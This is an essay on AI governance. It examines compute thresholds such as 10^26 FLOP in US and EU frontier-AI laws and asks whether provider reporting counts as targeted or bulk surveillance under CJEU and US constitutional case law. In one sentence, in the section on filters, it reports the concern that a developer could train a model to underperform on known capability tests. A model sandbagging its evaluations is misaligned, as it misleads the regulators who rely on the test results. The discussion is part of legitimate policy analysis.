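# Training-compute thresholds as a way to confine AI surveillance to frontier developers

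## Training compute, FLOP thresholds and the laws that use them

A compute threshold is a legal cutoff based on how much arithmetic goes into training an AI model. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States use these cutoffs to decide which developers of advanced AI have special duties. The recurring figure in American law is 10^26 operations, and few organisations can afford a training run that large.

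That scarcity also matters in arguments about privacy. Critics object that monitoring how people use large amounts of computing power amounts to surveillance of an industry and all its customers. One reply is that if only a handful of large firms ever cross the threshold, only they will be monitored, which makes the measure easier to defend as proportionate. Whether a threshold such as 10^26 FLOP can keep the monitoring of AI development away from nearly everyone depends on what it measures and on who must report what to whom once a model crosses it.

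### What the number counts

Training a model means feeding it data and adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it that turn an input into an output, to reduce its errors. This takes arithmetic, mostly multiplying and adding numbers with a decimal point. Each such calculation is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and training compute is the total number of operations used in training. American laws count "integer or floating-point operations", which also includes arithmetic on whole numbers.

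Training compute is a total number of operations, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article on the case for thresholds and their limits, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, wrongly describes the FLOPs in American bills as operations "per second", although the bills count a total.

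Nobody tallies the operations one by one. Developers and outsiders estimate them, and one common method starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × training time

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that chips reach in practice. It is normally 30 to 50 percent in a large run, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. An Nvidia H100 peaks at roughly 10^15 FLOP per second, so 100,000 of them peak at roughly 10^20. At full utilisation they would reach 10^26 FLOP in about a million seconds, or just under twelve days. At 40 percent they would need about 29 days.

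For a language model there is also a shortcut that needs no knowledge of the hardware:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or piece of a word. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. Meta published both inputs for Llama 3.1 405B, a model it released in 2024: 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplied out, that is 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European cutoff of 10^25 and below the American one. (Some newer designs switch on only part of the model for each token. For those, the formula takes only the active parameters.)

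The two methods require different information, which matters for monitoring. Usually only the developer knows the number of parameters and tokens, and many developers keep these secret. But a compute provider, meaning a company that rents out computing power, knows from its billing records how many chips a customer used and for how long, so it can calculate the most arithmetic the customer could have done. This is only an upper limit on training compute, because the customer may have spent those hours running a finished model.

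Neither formula determines which computation counts toward the total, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that there is no agreed standard. Published estimates typically cover only the final pre-training run, the long stage in which a model learns from a broad mass of data, while the European and state laws also count later stages such as fine-tuning.

### Why lawmakers chose it

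Compute thresholds are attractive largely because developers can estimate the size of a training run before it begins, since they have to reserve the chips and time in advance. A legislature worried about dangerous models would ideally regulate them by how dangerous they are, but developers learn what a model can do by testing it, which they cannot do until it exists.

Under California's frontier AI law, SB 53, a "frontier developer" includes anyone who has started training a model and "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to cross the law's threshold (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, as reproduced in the legislation archive AGORA). The law also requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple that determination is, and whether outsiders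 can verify it.

According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a model's error rate falls fairly smoothly as training compute increases, while its ability to do practical tasks improves less evenly. The paper therefore recommends using a compute threshold to identify models for closer scrutiny, and warns against treating it as a measure of risk in itself.

A high cutoff also spares universities, small companies and individual researchers without the law having to list them, because a run near the frontier takes specialised hardware and a great deal of money. California's legislators wrote that purpose into their findings, saying they wanted warning of risks from the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for legislators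 before the final votes, lists dropping models below the compute threshold among the changes that answered the bill's opponents.

Compute thresholds appealed to legislators from early on, partly because they would keep the state away from most of the field. But the legislators were thinking of the burden of compliance. Keeping the state from observing people is a different aim, and whether a threshold achieves it depends on what the law triggers when a developer crosses it.

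### Developer duties and provider reporting

A threshold can trigger duties for the developer, such as publishing safety plans, testing the model or reporting accidents. It can also require a compute provider to report on a customer. Both kinds of rule may use the same number, and people often discuss them together as "compute thresholds".

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, set two compute thresholds. Section 4.2(a) (Federal Register, 2023) required companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, the most powerful general-purpose models to tell the federal government about their training plans, who held the model's weights (its trained parameters) and how they protected them, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. The default cutoff was 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological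 sequence data, such as DNA.

Section 4.2(c) directed the Secretary of Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report whenever a foreign person used their services to train a large model that could assist malicious cyber activity. Each report would have to include at least the foreign person's identity and the existence of the training run. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have to give the same information to the American provider. Until the Secretary set other criteria, the rules would cover models that needed more than 10^26 operations and were trained on a single networked cluster with a peak speed of 10^20 operations per second, the speed of the 100,000-chip cluster in the example above.

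The order also had a reporting duty with no training threshold. Anyone who acquired a cluster of that speed had to report its location and total computing power, whatever they planned to use it for.

Sections 4.2(a) and 4.2(c) shared the figure of 10^26 operations but set out quite different reporting duties. Under 4.2(a), a developer applied the threshold to itself and reported on its own work, so it knew what the government had received. Under 4.2(c), a cloud provider reported on its customers, and nothing in the section required anyone to tell them. The provider would also have needed a way to find out which customers had crossed the threshold, whereas developers could count their own operations.

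### The main instruments

The table sets out the main American and European instruments, with the two parts of the executive order on separate rows.

| Instrument | Cutoff (total operations) | Who reports to whom | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110, developer reports | 10^26; 10^23 for biological-sequence models | Developer to the federal government | Revoked January 2025 |
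| US Executive Order 14110, cloud reports | 10^26, plus a minimum cluster speed | Cloud company to the Commerce Department, about foreign customers | Revoked January 2025 |
| US Commerce Department proposal on cloud customers (January 2024) | Left to the Secretary of Commerce | Cloud company to the Commerce Department, about foreign customers | Proposal; not final as of March 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Developer to the European Commission | In force; duties apply since August 2025 |
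| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Developer to the Office of Emergency Services | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Developer to an office in the Department of Financial Services | Enacted; takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Developer to the state emergency management agency and the Attorney General | Enacted; takes effect in stages from January 1, 2027 |

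The EU AI Act has the lowest general cutoff of the group. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and so poses a systemic risk. The developer must then notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. The Act calls the developer a "provider", meaning the firm that puts the model on the market, not a cloud company. The cutoff is more flexible than the American ones because the Commission can raise or lower it, and can also designate a model below it as a systemic risk.

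California, New York and Illinois define a frontier model in the same terms, and all three count later fine-tuning towards the compute total. New York's definition is in the State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the RAISE Act before it took effect, and Illinois's is in the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Latham & Watkins' client alert *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls the thresholds "materially identical" and says the laws differ in the duties they impose. California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York and Illinois give 72 hours. Only Illinois requires a yearly independent audit, starting in 2028. All three states reserve their heavier duties for developers with large revenues, and New York exempts accredited universities doing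 academic research.

The reports concern what the developer's own models have done or might do. An incident report gives the date, a short description of the event and why it qualifies. Large developers also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using their models internally. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) accurately describes the three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

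These laws rely on developers to recognise that they are covered. New York and Illinois require large developers to identify themselves in a disclosure statement, but California does not. No agency in the three states regularly receives computing records that would show whether a company that has not come forward has passed 10^26 operations. An agency that wanted to check would probably ask compute providers for their usage records.

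The Commerce Department's proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024), would have required cloud providers to report foreign training runs routinely, alongside a broader know-your-customer duty to verify who their foreign customers are. It contained no fixed compute threshold, because the Secretary of Commerce would set the technical conditions for a covered model and revise them as the technology changed.

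The Commerce Department's proposed rule based its reports on training runs on Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked on January 20, 2025. Its identity checks rested mainly on Executive Order 13984 of January 2021. A presidential notice of March 2026, available from govinfo, records the revocation of the first order and still lists the second among the measures taken under the continuing cyber emergency. AGORA's entry for the proposal, *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), based on a copy from March 2025, shows it as neither enacted nor finalised.

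### Where the word surveillance fits

Under every threshold in the table that is in force or about to take effect, the developer must do the reporting. SB 1047, the California bill that preceded SB 53, also used a cutoff of 10^26 and, as CSIS notes, placed obligations on compute providers as well as developers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, and SB 53 did not restore the duties on compute providers.

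The surviving laws require a firm in a risky business to tell a regulator about its own conduct, much as a drug company files its trial results or an airline reports a near miss. Much of what the firm produces goes on a public website. It would be a stretch to call this surveillance. One can object that the rules are costly or premature, but that objection has little to do with being watched. The term "surveillance" fits provider reporting much better, because there a company gives the state information about a customer's activity that it sees in the course of business.

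American export law already requires some reporting of this kind, but it is triggered by a user's location rather than the size of their training run. A rule in the Federal Register (2026) sets conditions for licences to sell certain advanced AI chips to China and Macau. One condition is that the company receiving the chips must screen its remote users to keep out unauthorised parties. Exporters must also give the Bureau of Industry and Security a list of intended remote cloud users in certain countries, including Belarus, China and Cuba, according to ArentFox Schiff's law firm alert *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Small customers in the listed countries are not exempt.

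## What makes surveillance targeted, and why that matters for proportionality

Defenders of provider reporting can answer the charge that it is surveillance by saying that the reports are targeted. Whether this answer works depends on what they mean by "targeted", a word people use for three different practices.

Investigators can target surveillance by individual suspicion, collecting information about a particular person they suspect, as they do with a wiretap warrant. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which prohibits unreasonable searches, allows a warrant only where there is probable cause.

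A law may instead use class targeting, which means defining a class of people or places in advance and demanding information about everyone in it, whether or not they are suspects. American banks, for example, must report cash transactions above $10,000 to the Treasury.

An agency may also collect data on everybody, or make companies keep it, and look up a few people afterwards. The lookups may be very selective, but the agency or the companies already hold everyone's data. Under the usual definitions, this selection after collection is a form of bulk surveillance.

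The difference matters most to people who aren't suspected of anything. When surveillance requires individual suspicion, the state gathers no data on them. Under class targeting, it gathers data on them only if they enter the class, which they can often foresee and sometimes avoid. Under selection after collection, their data is in a database whatever they do, and their privacy depends on the rules for searching it and on whether officials follow them.

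European law includes this difference in its definition of an interference with privacy. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that legally requiring companies to keep people's communications data interferes with their privacy, even if nobody ever looks at the data, it isn't sensitive, and nobody has been inconvenienced. An official's access to the data is a further interference. The interference from retention therefore remains even when careful searching limits the interference from access.

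### The four steps of the test

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights allows a limit on a right only if the limit has a basis in law, leaves the essence of the right intact and is proportionate. The proportionality test usually has four steps, which the directive at issue in *Digital Rights Ireland* can illustrate. The directive required phone and internet companies across the EU to keep records of who contacted whom, when, for how long and from where, but not of what they said. Companies had to keep the records for between six months and two years so that the authorities could use them against serious crime.

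| Step | What a court asks | Result for the 2006 directive | Does a narrow scope help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate aim | Does the measure pursue a goal that can justify limiting a right? | Passed | No |
| Suitability | Can it contribute to that goal? | Passed | No, and it may hurt |
| Necessity | Does it go further than the goal requires? | Failed | Yes |
| Final balance | Is the gain worth the cost to people's rights? | No separate ruling | Partly |

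A narrow scope does not help a measure pass the suitability test, because excluding people never makes it better at detecting what it is meant to detect. A monitoring rule that exempts everyone below 10^26 operations will miss any danger from them. But courts are fairly tolerant of such gaps. Opponents of the directive pointed out that criminals could use anonymous or uncovered means of communication, and the CJEU replied that this limited what the measure could achieve without making it unsuitable. A compute rule with loopholes might survive on the same reasoning.

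A measure's narrow scope matters most at the necessity step, where a court asks whether the measure could have covered fewer people or less data. It also matters in the final balancing step, because a narrow measure affects fewer people. But the court also weighs how much the measure reveals about each person, which covering fewer people doesn't reduce. If a rule requires a cloud company to describe a customer's training methods, the customer loses the same secrets whether the rule affects five firms or five hundred.

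The CJEU considers how many people a measure covers separately from how much it reveals about them, and sometimes lets a government cover everyone because the information reveals little. In the Irish case *Commissioner of An Garda Síochána* (2022), it confirmed that EU law lets states require companies to keep records of all their users' civil identities, even to fight ordinary crime. For example, a shop selling prepaid SIM cards may have to check each buyer's identity documents and record the details. The Court regards IP addresses, the numbers that identify an internet connection, as more revealing, but it also allows states to require their general retention for a limited period and under strict conditions.

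In April 2024 the Court went further and accepted general retention of IP addresses to combat online copyright infringement. It sat as a full court, which it does only in exceptionally important cases. EDRi's *CJEU saved the HADOPI* (2025), an analysis by a network of European digital-rights groups, treats the judgment as significant for the wider debate on compulsory data retention.

These rulings suggest that some compute rules hardly need the targeting argument. A know-your-customer check resembles the SIM card rule, and might be proportionate even if it covered every customer of every cloud company, because a name and an address reveal so little. Detailed logs of what customers run on rented chips reveal much more, so a government would have to justify the depth of the intrusion even if the rule affected only three firms.

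### What the CJEU asks of a criterion

The challenge in *Digital Rights Ireland* relied on privacy law protecting people who are not suspects. The advocacy group of that name told an Irish court that it owned a mobile phone, registered in June 2006, and had used it since. More than 11,000 people brought a parallel challenge in Austria. None of the challengers had to show that anyone had examined their records.

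The CJEU struck down the directive, largely because of whom it covered. The directive applied to all subscribers and all common means of electronic communication, and so to "practically the entire European population". It covered people with no link, even an indirect or remote one, to serious crime, and made no exception for lawyers or others with a duty of professional secrecy. It did not limit retention to data from a particular period, area or group of people likely to be involved in an offence. The Court also objected to the lack of rules on who could consult the data and for what purposes, so a narrower scope alone would not have made the directive valid.

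The judgment left open whether governments could order any preventive retention. In *Tele2 Sverige and Watson* (2016), which concerned national retention laws in Sweden and the United Kingdom, the Court again ruled out general retention for fighting crime but allowed states to adopt targeted retention. Such a law must limit the categories of data, the means of communication, the people affected and the storage period to what is strictly necessary. It must also rest on objective evidence that identifies a group of people whose data is likely to reveal at least an indirect link with serious crime. The law can define this group by geographic area if the area has a high risk of such crime.

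Four years later, the CJEU ruled on a group of French and Belgian cases in *La Quadrature du Net* (2020). According to its *Press Release No 123/20* (2020), the Court confirmed that states generally may not order the blanket transmission or retention of traffic and location data, even to protect national security. It made an exception for a state facing a serious threat to national security that is genuine and either present or foreseeable. The order must be limited in time and open to review by a court or independent body. The Court also restated that states may order targeted retention, limited by categories of persons or by geography.

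The national security exception matters because arguments for monitoring compute often rest on catastrophic risks. The CJEU explained in the Irish case that a threat to national security requires sufficiently concrete circumstances, and distinguished it from the general and permanent risk that serious trouble might occur. To collect everyone's compute records on this ground, a government would have to point to something more specific than the possibility that someone will someday train a dangerous model.

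In the same case, Ireland and France argued that targeted retention was too weak to be useful. The Court answered that criminal investigations do not depend on a single tool, and that states could combine targeted retention with identity records, IP addresses and "quick freeze" orders, which tell a company to preserve data it already holds. It added that the difficulty of defining a target group does not entitle a government to retain everybody's data. The judges also thought the Irish court had understood targeting too narrowly, since the authorities do not need to know in advance who the suspects are or where crimes will occur.

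Taken together, the judgments set four conditions for a criterion:

- Clear and precise legal rules must define it before collection starts, using objective and non-discriminatory factors.
- It must connect the people it covers with the aim of the measure, although the connection can be indirect.
- It has to limit the public affected in practice as well as on paper.
- The measure must last no longer than necessary, and the authorities must revise its coverage when the circumstances that justified it change.

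In the Irish case, the Court accepted that objective criteria other than persons and places are possible. It left national legislatures to find them, but warned that they may not use a new criterion to bring back general retention. If a compute threshold has a place in this case law, it is as one of these other criteria.

Even when a good criterion determines whose data is collected, the Court restricts how the data is used. Normally a court or an independent body must approve access in advance, and in criminal matters the police may usually see only suspects' data. The authorities must notify the people concerned once notice can no longer harm the investigation. Denmark suggested that police should be able to use data that companies had kept for national security. The Court refused because fighting crime is a less important aim and could not have justified collecting the data. By the same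 logic, a government that collected compute records to prevent catastrophes could not freely pass them to officials pursuing less important aims.

All these cases interpret a directive on electronic communications, and none concerned computing power. The Court was strict because call and location records allow very precise conclusions about people's private lives, including their habits, movements and friendships. A record that a company used 20,000 chips for six weeks might reveal trade secrets, but it would rarely reveal anything about someone's private life. A court reviewing a compute rule might therefore be more lenient. The conditions are still useful because they specify what makes a measure actually targeted.

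### Two hard examples

Under CJEU case law, a government may order targeted retention at places such as airports, railway stations, seaports and tollbooth areas without any specific indication that someone is preparing a crime. Phone companies would keep the traffic and location data of everyone who uses a device there, and officials with access could learn who was present and how they moved about.

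This meets the conditions for targeting because the boundary is objective, the place is especially vulnerable to serious crime, and people elsewhere are not covered. A large airport handles tens of millions of passengers a year, almost all of them innocent, but targeting in this sense requires neither suspicion nor a small number of people. That somewhat helps the case for compute thresholds, since nobody has to show that most firms above the line are dangerous.

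If a government designated one station after another, and then every town centre, it would eventually cover most of the population, even though each designation looked reasonable by itself. The requirement to limit in practice the public affected guards against this, because a court has to look at the total reach of a measure, and look again as that reach grows.

Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act is harder to classify. It lets intelligence agencies require American communications and cloud companies to hand over the calls, emails and internet messages of non-Americans whom the agencies believe to be abroad. The agencies choose selectors, such as email addresses or phone numbers, and obtain the communications linked to them. A special court approves yearly certifications that set the scope of the collection, but no judge approves individual targets.

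Collection under Section 702 thus begins with chosen accounts, which makes it narrower than the European directive. But it also takes in messages from the people who correspond with those accounts. Josh Richman writes in a June 2026 post on the technology blog Techdirt that when one of these people is an American, the National Security Agency stores the exchange in a large database, and the FBI can search for and read the American's side without a warrant. The American has almost no way of finding out. For that person, this is selection after collection, even though the agency can truthfully say that it targeted somebody else.

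The disagreement over what to call the programme reflects these two stages. *The 702 Ultimatum* (Guariglia, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, calls it a "mass surveillance authority", while the law describes it as targeting foreigners abroad. Each description fits part of the programme, and the dispute in Congress is mostly about the searches. According to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), on the community news site anoni.net, the authority lapsed on 12 June 2026, but collection has continued under a one-year certification that the court approved in March. Intelligence chiefs have asked Congress to restore the law, while advocacy groups want a warrant requirement for searches of Americans' data.

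The cloud reports in Executive Order 14110 would have had a similar starting point, because they applied only to foreign customers of American companies. As Section 702 shows, one cannot tell from a narrow definition of the target how much information about other people the authorities or the companies will hold. Anyone assessing the reporting rule has to check this separately for each stage.

### Where a compute threshold belongs

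Training a model with more than 10^26 operations is lawful and is not evidence that a firm has done or plans anything wrong, so crossing a compute threshold is not grounds for individual suspicion. A government that wanted to monitor a particular developer because of specific evidence would not need a threshold.

Defenders of a compute threshold present it as class targeting, and it fits that description well in several respects. The number is objective and applies equally to everyone. A legislature can publish it in advance, and a developer can usually tell before a training run whether it will cross the line. The class is also small. The link between the threshold and the aim of the surveillance is more contestable, since it depends on how well compute tracks danger, but the European cases require only an indirect link. Any law that fixes the figure in statute will have difficulty meeting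 the duty to revise a measure as circumstances change, though California's yearly review of its definitions goes some way towards doing so.

In practice, however, the same threshold can involve collecting data on all customers before selecting those above it, because a provider has to know roughly how much compute every customer uses to identify them. The legal assessment depends on where the provider gets that information and what the law requires it to do with it.

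Suppose the law requires a provider to report any customer above the threshold, and the provider identifies those customers from billing records it already keeps. The state has ordered no new collection and receives information only about the class it defined. EU law lets phone companies store traffic data for billing, though only until the period for disputing the bill or suing over it ends. Such a reporting rule is close to class targeting, and the label "targeted" seems fair.

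Suppose the law requires every provider to keep detailed usage records on every customer for two years, so that an agency can later search for large or split-up training runs. The directive that the CJEU struck down had this structure. Private companies held the data and the authorities saw only what they asked for, but the Court still found that the directive interfered with the rights of almost everyone in Europe. Compute records reveal less than the data kept under that directive, so the verdict on proportionality might differ, but the measure still would not be class targeting.

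Both laws could use the 10^26 threshold, so a reader who knew only the threshold couldn't tell which kind of surveillance it belonged to.

### Inspecting a dangerous business

If requiring developers to report on themselves is ordinary regulation, more intrusive monitoring of them may be too. American nuclear plants have resident government inspectors even when nobody suspects the operators of wrongdoing. Training the largest AI models may be comparable to running a nuclear plant.

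American constitutional law offers some support for this view. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a warrantless police inspection of a junkyard that took old cars apart. State law required the owner to hold a licence, record the vehicles and parts passing through the yard, and let the police examine the records and stock. The Court reasoned that the owner of a business in a "closely regulated" industry has a reduced expectation of privacy. It quoted an earlier case about a gun dealer, who enters the trade knowing that officials will inspect his records and stock.

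Inspections of this kind still have to meet three criteria. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry, warrantless inspections must be necessary to the regulatory scheme, and the law must provide an adequate substitute for a warrant. To do that, the law has to tell owners that inspections will occur and for what purpose, and limit inspectors' discretion over the time, place and scope of inspections.

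A new industry can still count as closely regulated. In the junkyard case, the court repeated an earlier warning that if only long-regulated industries qualified, new ones with enormous safety problems, such as nuclear power, could never be inspected without a warrant. This is probably the most useful passage for anyone who wants to treat frontier AI development as a closely regulated industry.

The doctrine has had critics from the start. The dissenters in *New York v. Burger* complained that the majority had found pervasive regulation in "the barest of administrative schemes", and doubted that junkyards were regulated more closely than most New York businesses. In *People v. Scott* (1992), New York's highest court rejected the *Burger* exception under the state's own constitution.

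The Supreme Court set a firm limit on police inspection of business records in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), a case that more closely resembles cloud computing. Los Angeles required hotels to record each guest's name, address, vehicle, length of stay and method of payment, and to keep the records for 90 days. Any police officer could demand to see them. A hotel owner who refused risked six months in jail and a $1,000 fine.

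The Court struck down the inspection rule by five votes to four because it gave hotels no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before they faced a penalty. The majority noted that it had recognised only four closely regulated industries in 45 years: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. It held that hotels did not belong with them because running a hotel is not intrinsically dangerous, though criminals can misuse one as they can almost any business. Justice Scalia, dissenting, thought it perfectly reasonable for police to look through a guest register to see whether the hotel was filling it in.

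The two cases fit the two uses of a compute threshold fairly well. A frontier developer looks more like the junkyard owner or the nuclear operator, since it chose a business that may itself be hazardous and can learn the rules beforehand. A cloud company looks more like a hotel, since it serves all kinds of customers, a few of whom may do something dangerous on its premises. A court that accepted the comparison would be more willing to approve unannounced inspections of the developer than open-ended demands for the cloud company's customer records.

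American law is also more permissive than European law about requiring businesses to keep records. The hoteliers did not challenge the duty to keep a guest register, and the U.S. Supreme Court stressed that its decision did not affect that duty. The constitutional problem arose when an officer demanded the register. Under the European approach, a duty to retain revealing records on everyone is already a serious interference. A law that made cloud companies log all their customers' usage would therefore raise its first legal problem in Europe when the logs were kept, and in the United States when the government demanded to see them.

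The right at stake in *Patel* belonged to the hotel. The lower court had described the register as the hotel's private property, and the required review would take place only if the hotel objected. A guest who wanted the record kept secret had to rely on the hotel to object. A cloud customer would similarly depend on its provider, which may have little reason to object, particularly if it values good relations with the government.

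Treating the monitoring of developers as regulation is persuasive, but it changes the argument for a threshold. The Supreme Court approved inspections of mines because the work was dangerous, the rules were detailed and operators knew what to expect, not because there were few mines. If frontier AI development qualifies on those grounds, the number of firms the threshold covers matters much less, and a rule covering fifty developers could be as legitimate as one covering five.

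It is unclear whether the industry qualifies yet. None of the three state laws on frontier models requires a licence to train them or provides for regular government inspections. A fairly modest scheme may be enough under *Burger*, but *Patel* suggests that courts will read the exception narrowly.

The comparison with a hazardous industry is even weaker for provider reporting. A firm that sets out to train one of the world's largest models can expect regulators to take an interest, but a university that rents chips to model the climate has not entered a dangerous trade and cannot be said to have accepted government oversight of its computing. Defenders of a reporting scheme that depends on records about such customers have to justify it as surveillance.

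## The argument that a compute threshold exempts nearly everyone

Supporters of compute thresholds seldom set out in full why a high cutoff should make monitoring acceptable. Most give it a sentence or two while discussing something else. Pieced together from what they have written, the argument has five premises:

1. The duty applies only to training above the cutoff.
2. Almost nobody except a few large firms trains above it.
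3. Those firms' models are the ones that pose the risk.
4. Nobody observes the people and firms below the cutoff.
5. The cutoff stays where it is, or moves only with the frontier, meaning the largest training runs of the day.

On this argument, the monitoring is proportionate in scope because it covers a small class of firms with a clear connection to its aim. The claim is limited to scope and does not address how much the monitoring reveals about those firms.

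The premises fit the CJEU's conditions for a targeting criterion fairly well. A published cutoff is a clear and objective rule (premise 1), and the danger of the largest models connects that rule with its aim (premise 3). The public affected stays small in practice if few firms exceed the cutoff and nobody monitors the rest (premises 2 and 4). Premise 5 is needed because the affected group can grow.

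Premises 2 and 4 are distinct but easy to confuse. A speed camera set to 200 kilometres per hour would photograph almost nobody, but it would still measure every passing car. Whether it observes the slower drivers depends on what it does with their readings, not on how few drivers reach 200 km/h.

Premise 4 is almost automatically true when developers report on themselves, as under the three state laws, but not when a cloud company has to identify its largest customers. Most published defences of thresholds concern duties on developers or AI regulation in general, so anyone who uses them to defend reporting by cloud companies needs to support premise 4 separately.

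### The case for a filter

Heim and Koessler (2024) make the fullest general case for thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds*. Both worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute in Oxford. They argue that more training compute tends to make a model more capable, and that a more capable model tends to pose greater risk because people can misuse it for worse things and rely on it more heavily. Both links are imperfect, so they call compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

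Heim and Koessler therefore use the threshold only as an "initial filter". When a model crosses it, the developer notifies the government and tests the model. The test results, rather than the compute figure, should then determine which safeguards the model needs. A developer that adopted precautions early should be able to drop them if they prove unnecessary.

They accept such a crude measure for much the same practical reasons that attracted legislators. They add that a developer using a given method can't reduce its training compute without getting a weaker model, and that a cloud company can check the figure without seeing the model's design or training data.

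Regulators in other fields use filters like this. The US Environmental Protection Agency starts an ecological risk assessment by checking whether contaminants exceed a set concentration, and studies the risk more thoroughly only if they do. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to assess the systemic risks they create, and defines "very large" as at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, although a platform doesn't suddenly become dangerous at that number.

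Transformer's autumn 2024 essay *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues against replacing thresholds with tests of every model for dangerous abilities. Developers would have to run thousands of evaluations on models that nobody expects to be dangerous, it argues, and the expense would put many startups out of business. The essay responds to critics who favoured such testing, including Governor Newsom, who had just vetoed SB 1047.

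*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives further reasons to doubt that capability tests could replace a threshold. There is no standard method for testing capabilities, so two competent evaluators may disagree about the same model. Outsiders need deep access to a model to test it well, and developers have been reluctant to give it. If the law relied on known tests, a developer could train its model to underperform on them.

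Transformer describes how a filter might work over time. A regulator would set the threshold above the compute used for GPT-4 and below the amount expected for its successor. Every model above the threshold would undergo tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping an amateur build a biological weapon. If the tests found nothing worrying at that level, the regulator could raise the threshold and wait for the next group of models.

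If a compute threshold flags a harmless model, later testing can correct the mistake. The EU AI Act, for example, lets a developer show that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding 10^25 FLOP. But a dangerous model that stays below the threshold isn't tested, so the mistake remains until somebody notices the danger in another way.

This makes a filter attractive to people who mainly want to avoid burdening harmless developers. It protects privacy less well, because clearing a developer does not undo the intrusion. A developer that passes its tests can stop testing, but if a cloud company has told the government about a customer's training run, the government still has that information after deciding that the customer is harmless. A first stage meant to protect privacy therefore has to be more accurate than one meant to limit burdens, or it has to reveal very little.

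### Who speaks of privacy and who speaks of burden

Most defenders of thresholds focus on regulatory burden. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* says that a threshold can target dangerous systems "without burdening small companies, academic institutions, and individual researchers". The Transformer essay, which doesn't discuss surveillance, says that only "a handful of the largest AI developers" would have to comply, and names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

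Some opponents of particular thresholds seem to agree that a rule is easier to justify if it covers only the largest firms. David Sacks, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, criticised a bill drafted by Anthropic that would treat models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier systems. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he wrote that some of its ideas could be reasonable "if limited to true frontier companies", but that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. He objects to where the bill draws the line and to the cost for startups.

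A burden argument needs only the first two premises, plus some reason to regulate the firms above the line. If a startup has no forms to file and no tests to run, the law has spared it the burden. But a firm with no legal duties can still be under observation. For example, a bank customer who deposits $500 in cash doesn't fill in a form for the Treasury, yet the bank has a record of the deposit.

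Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) take privacy seriously in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They point out that people do much of their economic, political, cultural and medical business on computers, so monitoring computation could expose almost any part of a person's life. They also acknowledge that cloud providers' reports on customer usage could reveal sensitive information about companies or individuals.

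Their first safeguard is to exclude small-scale AI computing and all non-AI computing from the rules. They support it with an estimate that data-centre AI chips made up fewer than one in 400,000 of the chips produced in 2022, and write that "No individual consumer, or even university lab or start-up" would be operating at the level of compute needed for a 10^26 run. They conclude that customer checks would impose "almost no privacy burdens on consumers" if the checks applied only to direct purchasers of large amounts of AI compute.

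This is the clearest published version of the privacy argument, and it is persuasive for consumers. A person editing photographs or playing a game isn't going to use thousands of AI chips for three months. But the customers below a compute threshold also include many organizations, such as hospitals, universities, newspapers and small companies, that rent AI chips directly and may have research or trade secrets to protect.

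The chip estimate is also less reassuring than it looks, because it counts a tiny processor in a household appliance and a data-centre AI chip as one chip each, although the second does vastly more arithmetic. Many people can share a data-centre chip through the cloud. The estimate shows that a rule about AI chips would exempt nearly all devices, but it doesn't measure how many people's work runs on the remaining chips.

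Sastry and colleagues present narrow scope as one safeguard among several. They also recommend reviewing thresholds at least once a year, limiting by statute what information regulators can request, and developing technology that, in the best case, would show a regulator only whether a computation complied with the rules. This position is weaker than treating narrow scope as sufficient, and more defensible.

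An earlier paper, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023), proposes that cloud companies verify customers who buy compute above a threshold, keep records, look for fraud and report customers who match a high-risk profile set by the government. The threshold should capture high-risk frontier development while sparing other developers. The paper rejects monitoring the compute of all AI models, on the grounds that this would collect too much information to be useful and burden industry too much.

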